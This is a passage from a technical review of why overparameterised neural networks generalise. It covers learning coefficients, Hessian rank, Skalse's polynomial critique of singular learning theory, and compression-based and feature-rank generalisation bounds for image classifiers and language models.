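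Kurumadani explains the formula by counting effective parameters. In a tanh network with one input, one output and no biases, each hidden neuron has two weights, and each neuron that the true function needs counts as two effective parameters. Spare neurons add further effective parameters at a diminishing rate. If all the spare weights are zero, the first additional parameter takes one spare neuron, the second takes three more, the third five more, and so on, following the powers of x in the series for tanh. If the spare neurons instead start as copies of a needed neuron but with zero outgoing weight, the successive parameters take two, three, four and so on. Any neurons left over count as a fraction of the next parameter. The arrangement that adds fewer effective parameters gives the coefficient.

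With ten neurons, two of them needed, the total to reach is 8. The first list of numbers reaches it after 2.8 terms (1, 3 and four fifths of 5), and the second after 2.75. The effective number of parameters is therefore 4 + 2.75 = 6.75, compared with 20 actual parameters. The same rule gives the other rows of this table.

| Hidden neurons | Neurons the true function needs | Parameters | Effective parameters, 2λ |
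|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 13.9 |

The effective parameter count is lower when the true function needs fewer neurons. Widening the network from 10 neurons to 100 adds 180 parameters but only about seven effective ones, because each additional effective parameter takes more neurons than the last, and the effective count grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons. Tanh networks have no rescaling symmetry, so the architecture itself removes no dimensions, but at suitable solutions the network behaves as if it had a small fraction of its parameters. This redundancy is as large as the original hypothesis needed, but it depends on the function being learned.

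The bound is less informative for some networks with several inputs. For example, if the true function is zero, a linear network with d inputs, d hidden neurons and d outputs (d even) has an exact coefficient of 3d²/8, while the bound is d²/2.

### The learning coefficient and the Hessian

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the Hessian of an analytic expected loss has rank at most 2λ at any local minimum. MacKay's soft count for the same Hessian is never larger than the rank, so it is also at most 2λ.

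The proof uses coordinates around the minimum in which the excess loss is a sum of r squares, where r is the rank, plus a non-negative function of the remaining coordinates. The squares alone would give λ = r/2. Adding the non-negative function can only shrink the region of low loss, so λ is at least r/2.

In one of their examples, the same function has different local coefficients at different parameter settings of one model. The model has 26 parameters. It multiplies three inputs by one matrix to get two hidden values, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get ten outputs. The true function copies the first input to the first output and sets the other outputs to zero. At three parameter settings that compute this function exactly, 2λ is 14, 21 and 14, while the Hessian ranks are 14, 21 and 12. The rank is lower than 2λ at the third setting because the weights into and out of one hidden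 value are all zero, and the Hessian doesn't capture the effect of changing both sets of weights together.

Muta and Imaizumi also connect λ to a guarantee that doesn't require Bayesian learning. They count how many loss functions one needs so that every loss function the network can reach within a distance δ of a solution is within τ of one of them. This covering number is at most

(1 + 2L/(τ − ρ))^(2λ), for τ > ρ,

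where ρ is a constant times δ², and L limits how quickly the loss changes along the directions that matter. With high probability, the generalisation gap near the solution is then at most 96√(2λLB/n), plus another constant times δ² and a small allowance for chance, where B is the largest possible loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly.

The assumptions are strong. The model must be able to match the best possible predictor exactly, and training must end close to a global minimum of the expected loss. The loss gradients must also vary little from example to example in flat directions, as they do for the usual log loss. The constants are also large. With L = B = 1, the first term falls below 1 only with more than about 18,000λ examples, which is over 90 million for λ = 5,000. The rough classical formula, which uses the full parameter count, gives a bound for Skalse's network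 that falls below 1 at about a million examples.

The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer λ to the Hessian's rank. Muta and Imaizumi first prove the covering bound with the rank as the exponent, then replace the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large, so the version with the rank is at least as tight. The result links the learning coefficient to ordinary generalisation theory, but the extra information in λ does not improve the bound.

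### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Researchers estimate λ for larger networks by sampling. Suppose we draw parameter settings w with probability proportional to exp(−βnK(w)), where β is a positive number. If V(t) is proportional to t^λ, the expected excess loss K is exactly λ/(βn), so multiplying it by βn gives λ. For a single parameter w, this gives ½ when K(w) = w² and ¼ when K(w) = w⁴.

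To get the local coefficient, one starts at the trained solution w* and takes many gradient steps with random noise added to each, along with a pull back towards w* that keeps the samples nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n.

Muta and Imaizumi used 2,500 steps in their tests and discarded the first 750. In networks with a smooth variant of ReLU, the number of large Hessian eigenvalues was roughly at most twice the estimate. In ReLU networks, whose loss isn't analytic, the results did not clearly support their inequality.

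Early estimates show how inaccurate such sampling can be. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, using true functions that need three, four or five neurons. For ReLU networks the estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise with complexity, as the theory predicts, but the whole rise is about one standard deviation. The values also seem far too low. At the five-neuron solution, the Hessian has rank 16, with three independent directions for each neuron and one for the constant term. Muta and Imaizumi's inequality then implies that λ is 8 or more. This bound applies at least to the smooth version of the network, for which the estimate was 0.556.

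Murfet and colleagues took the low values as evidence that the loss isn't quadratic near the solution. But extra terms in the loss could only raise λ above 8. A model consisting of a single constant has λ = ½, so most of the samples may have come from networks whose hidden neurons were all off, which output only a constant.

Even a good sampler measures λ at a limited resolution. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. At tolerances much larger than this, the w⁴ term dominates and the volume shrinks with exponent ¼, while at much smaller ones the c²w² term dominates and the exponent is ½. The learning coefficient λ is therefore ½, but a learner with far fewer than 5,000 (1/0.0002) examples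 would behave as if it were ¼.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance rather than in the limit, though how to choose the tolerance remains open. They also replace the training loss with the difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network. With the training loss, two different functions with the same average loss would count as equivalent, and the coefficient would be undefined for networks whose training hasn't reached a minimum.

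Recent work uses the estimates mainly to track changes during training. Kurumadani summarises three studies from 2025. Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a scalable estimator and found that its values reflect differences in how networks were trained. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used changes in the coefficient to divide the training of transformers into stages, many of which coincided with interpretable changes inside the model. George Wang and colleagues used a refined version of the coefficient to track attention heads as they specialised.

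### Grokking

In grokking, the same network first memorises and then generalises, so the two can be compared directly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained two-layer networks, with neurons that square their input, on addition modulo a prime p (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random starts. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on held-out sums stayed low for a long time. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as held-out accuracy climbed, although they computed it only from training data.

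The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed a similar path until the network had learned the task, then began to rise while the coefficient kept falling until it levelled off. A network can therefore still be getting simpler by one measure but not by the other.

Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't explain why it falls. For a network with K hidden neurons, the formulas give at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for the final one. In the main experiment these come to about 27,000 and 81,000, so the value is larger for the final solution, although the measured λ falls. The two values aren't comparable, because the first formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out two thirds of the parameters. The evidence that λ falls comes from the measurements.

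Their results for different widths are harder to reconcile with the theory. The final coefficient grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned the task. Levine notes that such a network can compute addition modulo p exactly with 2p − 1 neurons, which is 105 for p = 53. If training had left the other neurons redundant, the coefficient should level off or grow slowly, as it does for tanh networks. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the wide networks are not small networks with spare neurons attached. Training apparently doesn't lead to the lowest available coefficient, which a Bayesian learner would eventually favour.

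### Skalse's polynomial example

Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he objects to the step from a low learning coefficient to a simple function. His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four. Murfet's reply implies that the original version was

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training example is f(1) = 1, and both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit it. Skalse says that the constant is the better guess but that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because the parameters around it can move in more directions without changing the function. Learning would therefore favour the more complex solution.

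Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower coefficient. We can calculate it, taking each function in turn as the truth and assuming that the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial. The excess loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in those five coefficients. No parameter appears in more than one of them, so their contributions to λ add up:

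- If a coefficient's true value is 0 and it is a product of j parameters, its squared error is the product of their squares. This contributes ½ to λ, with a multiplicity of up to j, reached where all j parameters are zero.
- If its true value is 1, the settings that give exactly 1 form a smooth surface, and the squared error grows quadratically away from it. This also contributes ½, with multiplicity 1.

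Each of the five coefficients contributes ½ to the learning coefficient λ whichever function is true, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴. An ordinary five-parameter polynomial has the same λ, so the ten extra parameters don't change it.

The maximal multiplicities do differ. The values of m − 1 add up across independent groups of parameters, which gives 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴. A higher multiplicity slightly lowers the free energy, so this version of the example favours the constant. Skalse later said that he had put the parameters the wrong way round and corrected the post. If the constant term is now the product of five parameters and the x⁴ term has only one, the multiplicities swap. The small log log n term then favours x⁴, as he intended, but the learning coefficients are still equal.

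His argument about directions is about the Hessian. If the order is reversed and all the parameters of the zero coefficients are set to zero, the Hessian has rank 1 at x⁴ and rank 2 at the constant, so x⁴ does have more flat directions. But 2λ is 5 in both cases, because moving several parameters together changes the function in ways that the Hessian doesn't capture. If the learner has seen only the example f(1) = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and every exact fit has λ = ½.

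It is easy to build an example that does what Skalse wanted. Consider the one-parameter model

f(x) = (1 + u³)x⁴.

At u = 0, the coefficient 1 + u³ equals 1 and the model computes x⁴. Nearby, the error in the coefficient is u³, so the excess loss is proportional to u⁶ and λ = 1/6. At u = −1, the model computes the zero function. Nearby, 1 + u³ is approximately 3(u + 1), so the excess loss is approximately quadratic in u + 1 and λ = ½, three times the value for x⁴.

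Suppose the prior is uniform for u between −2 and 2, and the only training example is f(0) = 0, which every value of u fits. The values of u that put the coefficient of x⁴ within 0.001 of 1 form an interval of length 0.2, about 300 times longer than the interval that puts it within 0.001 of 0. The posterior probability is therefore much higher near x⁴ than near zero, and Skalse is right that nothing in the general theory prevents this.

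He concludes that singular learning theory can't explain generalisation because it abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. That is a little too strong, since λ is calculated from the loss, which depends on the map. But Watanabe's theorems hold for both good and bad maps. To explain why neural networks generalise, one also has to show that their maps give low coefficients to the functions that matter in practice.

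### Replies to the objection

Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher coefficient, so a low coefficient doesn't always mean a simple function. He said that λ measures how hard it is to represent a function with the parameters of a particular model. It differs from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which is roughly what Skalse had in mind.

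Murfet thinks the theory comes close to solving the first of his two puzzles of generalisation, how an overparameterised model can generalise at all. The gaps he lists are the limit of infinite data, the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and some technical conditions. The tanh networks above support his view on this puzzle, since a network with 200 parameters can have fewer than 14 effective ones.

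Murfet conceded that the existing results are far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. An explanation would require knowing what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, and what makes a dataset natural. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

Murfet still thinks the theory makes the second puzzle more precise. For a learner that draws one parameter setting from the posterior, the expected loss on new data is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n. L₀ is the loss of the best solution, and the constant ν, called the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary across the posterior. The puzzle is then why L₀, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse agrees this is a real step but expects more progress from studying the parameter-function map directly.

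Hoogland objected that the polynomial is unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same throughout parameter space. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ never changes the function the model computes. Neural networks also have symmetries that exist only at some parameter settings, such as shifting a ReLU network's invisible bends. Simpler functions have more of these local symmetries, so in neural networks they should have lower coefficients. Hoogland suggested comparing each solution's coefficient with the highest value in the same model, to remove the effect of symmetries that all solutions share.

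Skalse agreed that his polynomial is pathological, and said that low coefficients are almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. But he argued that this correlation is an additional fact about neural networks and doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorems. The one-parameter example supports him, because x⁴ and zero have different coefficients there even though the model has no symmetries.

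Another commenter proposed a way to derive the missing fact. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generates the data, and we fit a network with four. The fourth neuron is redundant at the best solutions. If its outgoing weights are zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any values. A network therefore has more degeneracy and a lower λ when a narrower network generates the data. Kurumadani's formula confirms this for tanh networks with one input, where a true function that needs two neurons gives about a third as many effective parameters as one that needs nine.

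Skalse answered that this assumes what needs explaining. If we suppose that small networks describe the world well, we have already supposed that the inductive bias of neural networks suits the world. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the assumption is only about the world. Skalse then divided the explanation into two claims: neural networks favour functions that small networks can compute, and such functions are common in the world. He thought the first was not too hard to justify. We can prove it with singular learning theory in cases like the tanh networks, but only for Bayesian learners with plenty of data. The second is empirical, and an explanation based on any other inductive bias would need a similar claim.

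## Guarantees from compression and from low-rank features

A low effective dimension would explain generalisation most convincingly if it came with a proven bound on error on new data. Learning coefficients and Hessian counts either lack such a bound or have one with constants too large to be useful. Research on compression has made more progress by using description length instead of dimension. If a trained network fits its data and takes few bits to write down, we can bound its error on new data with a short argument, however many parameters the architecture has.

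### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training needs to adjust. They chose a random starting point θ₀ for the D parameters and a random D × d matrix P, and kept both fixed. They then set the network's parameters to θ₀ + Pv and trained only the d entries of v. They repeated this with larger d until the network reached 90% of the performance of one trained in the ordinary way, and called that d the intrinsic dimension.

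"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where each group must add up to a given total. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, so random subspaces start to contain a solution once they have 10 dimensions. The interpretation is less exact for a classifier, because the networks that reach 90% of full accuracy fill a region with as many dimensions as the whole parameter space, which leaves no fixed number of conditions to count. Whether a random subspace meets that region depends on how large the region is and how it lies relative to the starting point.

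| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |

The random-label row is the most important. No network can predict random labels on new images, so Li and colleagues set the threshold for that row at 90% training accuracy. For the same network, with five hidden layers of 400 neurons, the intrinsic dimension is only about 750 with the true labels and about 250 times larger with random labels. The functional dimension of the architecture is 957,610 in both cases.

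The intrinsic dimension also hardly depends on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of 1.33. It does depend on how well the architecture suits the data. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, but LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels, and its intrinsic dimension rises from 290 to 1,400. The intrinsic dimension can also be large, and was above 500,000 for a network with 1.2 million parameters on ImageNet.

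Because the random directions are fixed before training, the restricted network has only 750 parameters. It is also compressed, since anyone with the random seeds can rebuild it from those 750 numbers, which take 24,000 bits at 32 bits each. Random labels for the 50,000 training images would take about 166,000 bits, so the network describes most of the true labels in about a seventh of that space. Fitting random labels takes 190,000 numbers, or about 6 million bits, which is far more than the labels themselves take.

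### From a short description to a bound

By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected error of a function chosen in advance exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). To cover functions chosen after seeing the data, we give each function f a weight P(f) in advance, with the weights adding up to at most 1. We then allow f a failure probability of δP(f). The total failure probability is at most δ, and solving for ε gives, for all functions at once,

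R[f] ≤ R_S[f] + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The weights P, called a prior, must be fixed independently of the training data but need not reflect anyone's beliefs. Equal weights for N functions give the classical bound for a finite collection. Unequal weights give a tighter bound on the gap for some functions and a looser one for others, so the functions that memorise random labels can stay in the collection without loosening the guarantee for the rest.

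The weights P(f) can come from a code in which no description is the beginning of another. Giving each function with an L-bit description the weight 2^(−L) then keeps the total at or below 1. An ordinary file of C bits can be converted into such a description with a small increase in length, so ln(1/P(f)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

For the MNIST network above, C is 24,000, so this comes to about 16,656. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) adds 3. Dividing the total by 2n = 100,000 gives 0.167, and the square root of that is 0.41. If the training error is about 10%, the error on new digits is at most about 51%. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the bound is loose but not vacuous.

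The same calculation shows why the method can't give a false guarantee for random labels. There are 10^n ways to label n images with ten classes, and only a tiny fraction can have descriptions much shorter than n log₂ 10 bits. A network that fits random labels perfectly is a description of them, so it almost certainly needs about that many bits. The square root is then at least about √(ln 10/2), or 1.07, for any n.

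PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument from one network to a distribution Q of acceptable networks, such as all the settings in a flat region. The complexity term is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and the prior. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability V, this divergence is ln(1/V), so describing a large region takes little information.

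If the region that fits the data well has a prior volume of about n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient and n the number of examples, its description length is about λ ln n. With 50,000 examples and λ = 5,000, the resulting bound on the gap between the average training error and the average error on new data is about 0.74. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a λ of about 90. Volume therefore gives a guarantee, but for a given gap it requires a much smaller λ than Watanabe's asymptotic formula suggests.

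### Bounds for image classifiers

In 2018, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* gave the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks of practical size by compressing trained networks with standard tools. It guaranteed an ImageNet error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing, and the paper describes its bounds as far from tight.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, improved on this by training in a random subspace, rounding each coordinate to one of a few learned values, and encoding common values with fewer bits. For MNIST, their best description takes 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,040 bits, compared with 6.23 kilobytes in earlier work. With 60,000 training images, the formula above gives a gap of about 13 percentage points. Their tighter version of the bound limits the total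 error to 11.6%.

The table gives their bounds on the error, all with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed before seeing any data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column look far better but explain less. To get them, Lotfi and colleagues train a network on part of the data, then use the rest to bound the error of a second network, described by how it differs from the first. That description can be almost empty, in which case the bound amounts to testing the first network on images it hasn't seen. As they point out, this doesn't limit or explain the learning that produced the first network.

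The bounds with a fixed prior depend on the data as an explanation of generalisation should. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension they tried. When they shuffled the pixels, a convolutional network lost its advantage over a fully connected one of the same size. They also found that computing each training step from the whole dataset instead of random batches hardly changed the results (11.2% against 11.55% on MNIST), so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent doesn't seem necessary for finding compressible solutions.

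These results don't fully explain the original puzzle, for two reasons. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the ordinary one. The bounds also gave better guarantees for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks usually generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that better compression might reverse this pattern in the bounds.

### Bounds for language models

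For text, it is unclear what to count as an independent example. Treating each document as one example is safe, but it makes the sample small. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless obtained document-level bounds for models with over 800 million parameters, but only by compressing them heavily. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the models with non-vacuous bounds generated ungrammatical text.

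The 2024 paper instead bounds the error per token, which gives a far larger sample, and its bounds extend to models with 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is narrower, though, because it covers only the average loss if each next token in the training text were drawn again after the same preceding words, so it doesn't directly cover documents on new subjects.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound and applied it to Pythia, a family of openly published language models. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computing. Rounding each parameter to 3 bits gives a description length of about 0.1 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a typical model, they estimated a generalisation gap of at most 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. Guessing at random among 50,000 possible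 tokens gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous.

Low effective dimension explains little of this success. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter isn't overparameterised, and rounding its parameters to 3 bits removes none of them. Whether such models contain much less information than their parameters could hold is more relevant to the redundancy hypothesis.

Prequential coding is one way to estimate how much information a trained network contains. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training data in batches, encoding each batch with the predictions of the network trained on the earlier ones, and the receiver trains an identical copy. At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The estimate is the total number of bits sent minus the number needed to encode the same data with the final network.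 In a graph of the training loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

By this estimate, the information in the Pythia models grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But below about 20 billion parameters, the estimate is higher than the size of the rounded model, so it gives worse bounds at the sizes Finzi and colleagues tested.

The subtraction isn't a real compression method, because it doesn't produce a file from which one can rebuild the network without the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify it by proving that, for networks that fit their training labels almost exactly, the estimate is on average at least the length of the trained parameters in a certain ideal code. Nobody can write down that code, because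 it depends on the unknown distribution of the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the generalisation error.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a method that does produce a file. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a stronger teacher model selects one for the student to learn from. The file records only which candidate the teacher selected, because the receiver can generate the same candidates from a shared random seed. Recording each selection takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions. The length of the file depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not on the number of parameters.

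For models trained on the efficient amount of data, the file takes about 1 bit per parameter. Using 1 bit instead of 3 in Finzi and colleagues' formula, and ignoring rounding error, would reduce the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and find that larger models have much shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss. Lotfi and colleagues had hoped for a result in this direction, and it is good evidence that the parameter count overstates how much a large model has learned.

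Guarantees can be tighter still when they cover only the last stage of training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a flexible teacher, then a student that imitated it by adjusting a small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy. Like a prior trained on part of the data, the original model adds nothing to the bound's complexity term, so the bound explains only what the further training added. The bound also requires the original model to be chosen independently of the training questions.

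### Dimension from the features of each layer

Compression treats a network as a file. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead derive a bound from the features that a trained network computes, meaning the outputs of each layer's neurons. Up to constants and logarithms, and under conditions described below, their bound for fully connected networks is

gap ≤ √((1/n)·Σ (d_l + d_{l−1})·r_l),

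where the sum runs over the layers, d_{l−1} and d_l are the numbers of inputs and outputs of layer l, and r_l is the effective rank of the features that enter it. The effective rank counts the directions in which those features vary enough to matter for the output at a chosen resolution.

If the inputs to a layer lie almost entirely in an r-dimensional subspace, most of the layer's weights have no noticeable effect. It takes about r numbers per output to specify what the layer does on the subspace, and about r numbers per input to specify the subspace itself. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but if its effective rank is 12, it contributes only 98,304 to the sum.

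Li and Xu tested this on fully connected networks trained on MNIST and on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They call the sum, including its logarithmic factors, the Riemannian Dimension. The table shows some of their results. Its second-to-last column is the square root of the ratio of that dimension to the number of training images (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10), which is roughly the bound with its constants set to 1.

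| Network | Parameters | Total effective rank | Riemannian Dimension | Approximate bound on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64 | 6.0 million | 4,970 | 64.3 million | 33 | 0.021 |
| Fully connected, width 4,096 | 114.9 million | 3,908 | 48.0 million | 28 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 23,432 | 8.8 million | 13 | 0.075 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 37,768 | 10.0 million | 14 | 0.070 |
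| ResNet-110 | 1.72 million | 6,925 | 2.6 million | 7 | 0.058 |

All of these bounds are far above 1 and therefore vacuous, as are those for the eight networks left out of the table. Li and Xu emphasise that their dimension is far below the VC dimension, by a factor of about 1,000 for ResNet-110. But it is higher than the parameter count in 12 of the 13 networks, all except the widest fully connected one. When the features have full rank, the formula gives a layer a value larger than its number of weights, and the logarithms raise the total further.

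The total effective rank of the fully connected networks falls from 4,970 to 3,908 as the width grows from 64 to 4,096. Almost all of the fall comes from the second hidden layer, which has 2,048 neurons in every network and whose output drops in rank from 2,048 to 1,009. In the layers that get wider, the ranks add up to 161 at width 64 and 147 at width 4,096. The extra neurons therefore add almost no new directions, much as widening left the intrinsic dimension on MNIST nearly unchanged.

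In the ResNets, the total rises from 23,432 at depth 20 to 37,768 at depth 32, then falls steadily to 6,925 at depth 110. Many layers of the deepest network, including the input layer, have an effective rank of zero. This means that their features fall below the chosen resolution after Li and Xu have scaled them by their estimated effect on the output. The network's answer still depends on the image, since the network classifies about 94% of test images correctly.

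That scaling is uncertain. They estimate how strongly the output depends on a layer by multiplying the norms of all later weight matrices, and they acknowledge that this product alone doesn't certify an upper bound. Across 100 layers, norms of 0.9 would multiply to less than 0.00003. A ResNet has connections that carry the signal past each block of layers, so the product could greatly understate the effect of early features. Their theorem covers only fully connected networks.

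For those networks, Li and Xu prove two versions of the bound. The first needs no special condition on the features, but its effective ranks depend on how the features vary over all possible data, which nobody can observe. The second uses only the training data, but assumes that the features of new data don't vary much more than the training features in the directions that matter, and stay below the resolution in the others. This assumption has to hold for every layer and every parameter setting the theorem covers. Li and Xu leave open whether learned features satisfy it, and the same doubt arose about flat directions of the loss.

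A bound based on features can be non-vacuous, though only narrowly. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the number of features in a fixed dictionary that a language model uses. For the smallest GPT-2, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing, but with a smaller calibration set it rises to 20.11, above the level for guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Both models use nearly the whole dictionary by this count, so the result isn't evidence that they use few features.

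### Do the bounds remove the mystery?

Wilson, a co-author of several of these papers, argues that they do. He thinks people believe deep learning defies theory because they rely on theories that penalise a model for everything it could express. Bounds with a prior penalise only the solution that training returns. To compute such a bound, he says, one trains a network with any method, measures its training error and compressed file size, and puts both into the formula.

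Wilson also answers a challenge from Zhang and colleagues, who wrote that a good measure of generalisation must distinguish networks trained on real labels from networks trained on random ones. He is clearly right that description length does this. Like Skalse, he attributes generalisation to a preference for simple functions.

However, he overstates how tight the bounds are. He cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error, but it uses a prior trained on part of the data, and Lotfi and colleagues, Wilson among them, argue that such a bound does not explain generalisation. The bound that covers all of the learning is 58.2%, whereas good networks misclassify about 5% of test images, so most of their success on CIFAR-10 is still not guaranteed.

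A deeper limitation is that a bound takes the trained network as given. If the network fits the data and has a short description, it will generalise, however it was found. Zhu and colleagues use this by searching with a large model and computing the bound for a small one. Answering Skalse's question requires explaining the search, because training might never find a network that fits the data and has a short description, even if one exists. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of training curves shows that the complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

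Wilson divides the missing explanation into two claims, much as Skalse did in his exchange with the commenter. The first is that neural networks are biased towards solutions with short descriptions, and the second is that real data tend to have them. He cites experiments in support of both, but calls it an open question why the bias seems to be stronger in larger networks. He tentatively gives the same explanation that Maddox and colleagues gave for double descent, that flat solutions take up more of the parameter space in larger networks.

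## The rival view that volume in parameter space matters, not dimension

Wilson's tentative explanation depends on how much of the parameter space a solution takes up. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Ard Louis, Chris Mingard and Skalse make volume the main explanation of generalisation and give dimension no special role. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse sums up the view as the claims that simple functions occupy exponentially more of the parameter space than complex ones, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves roughly like drawing parameters at random until they fit the training data. Together these claims imply that training usually ends at a simple function, even if the network can express far more complex functions that fit equally well.

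*Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) treats the two claims as separate hypotheses, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Redundancy has a different role here than in the original hypothesis. A network may be able to express nearly every function and still have far more parameter settings for some functions than for others.

### The coding argument

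Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. Skalse's approximate relation is P(f) ≈ 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f in bits. A function that takes 20 bits to describe would fill about a millionth of the parameter space, and a 40-bit function would fill about a millionth of that.

The argument for this relation comes from coding theory. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the parameters can in principle calculate P(f) for every function. They can then build a code that gives common functions short codewords, much as Morse code gives common letters short signals. The codeword for f needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Together with a program of c bits that describes the architecture, the distribution and the code, it specifies f completely. The shortest description of f can't be longer than this one,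 so

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

K(f) can't be computed in general, so *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses a version of the bound with an approximate complexity K̃, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

Both formulas give only an upper bound, so although a function that fills much of the space must be simple, a simple function may fill almost none of it. Even a model that gave every function the same probability would satisfy the bound. Valle Pérez and his co-authors accept that the argument doesn't prove a bias exists, only that any bias must favour simple functions.

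A commenter under Skalse's post added that the bound holds for any model with a short description, including polynomials, so it can't explain why neural networks generalise better than other models. The commenter thinks the difference lies in how many useful simple functions are hard to express in a model. Neural networks have this limitation too, since a function that a short program computes with a loop can be hard to express in a network without loops. Skalse considers it an open question which measure of complexity networks favour. For fully connected networks, he expects something close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function.

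### Measuring the bias in small networks

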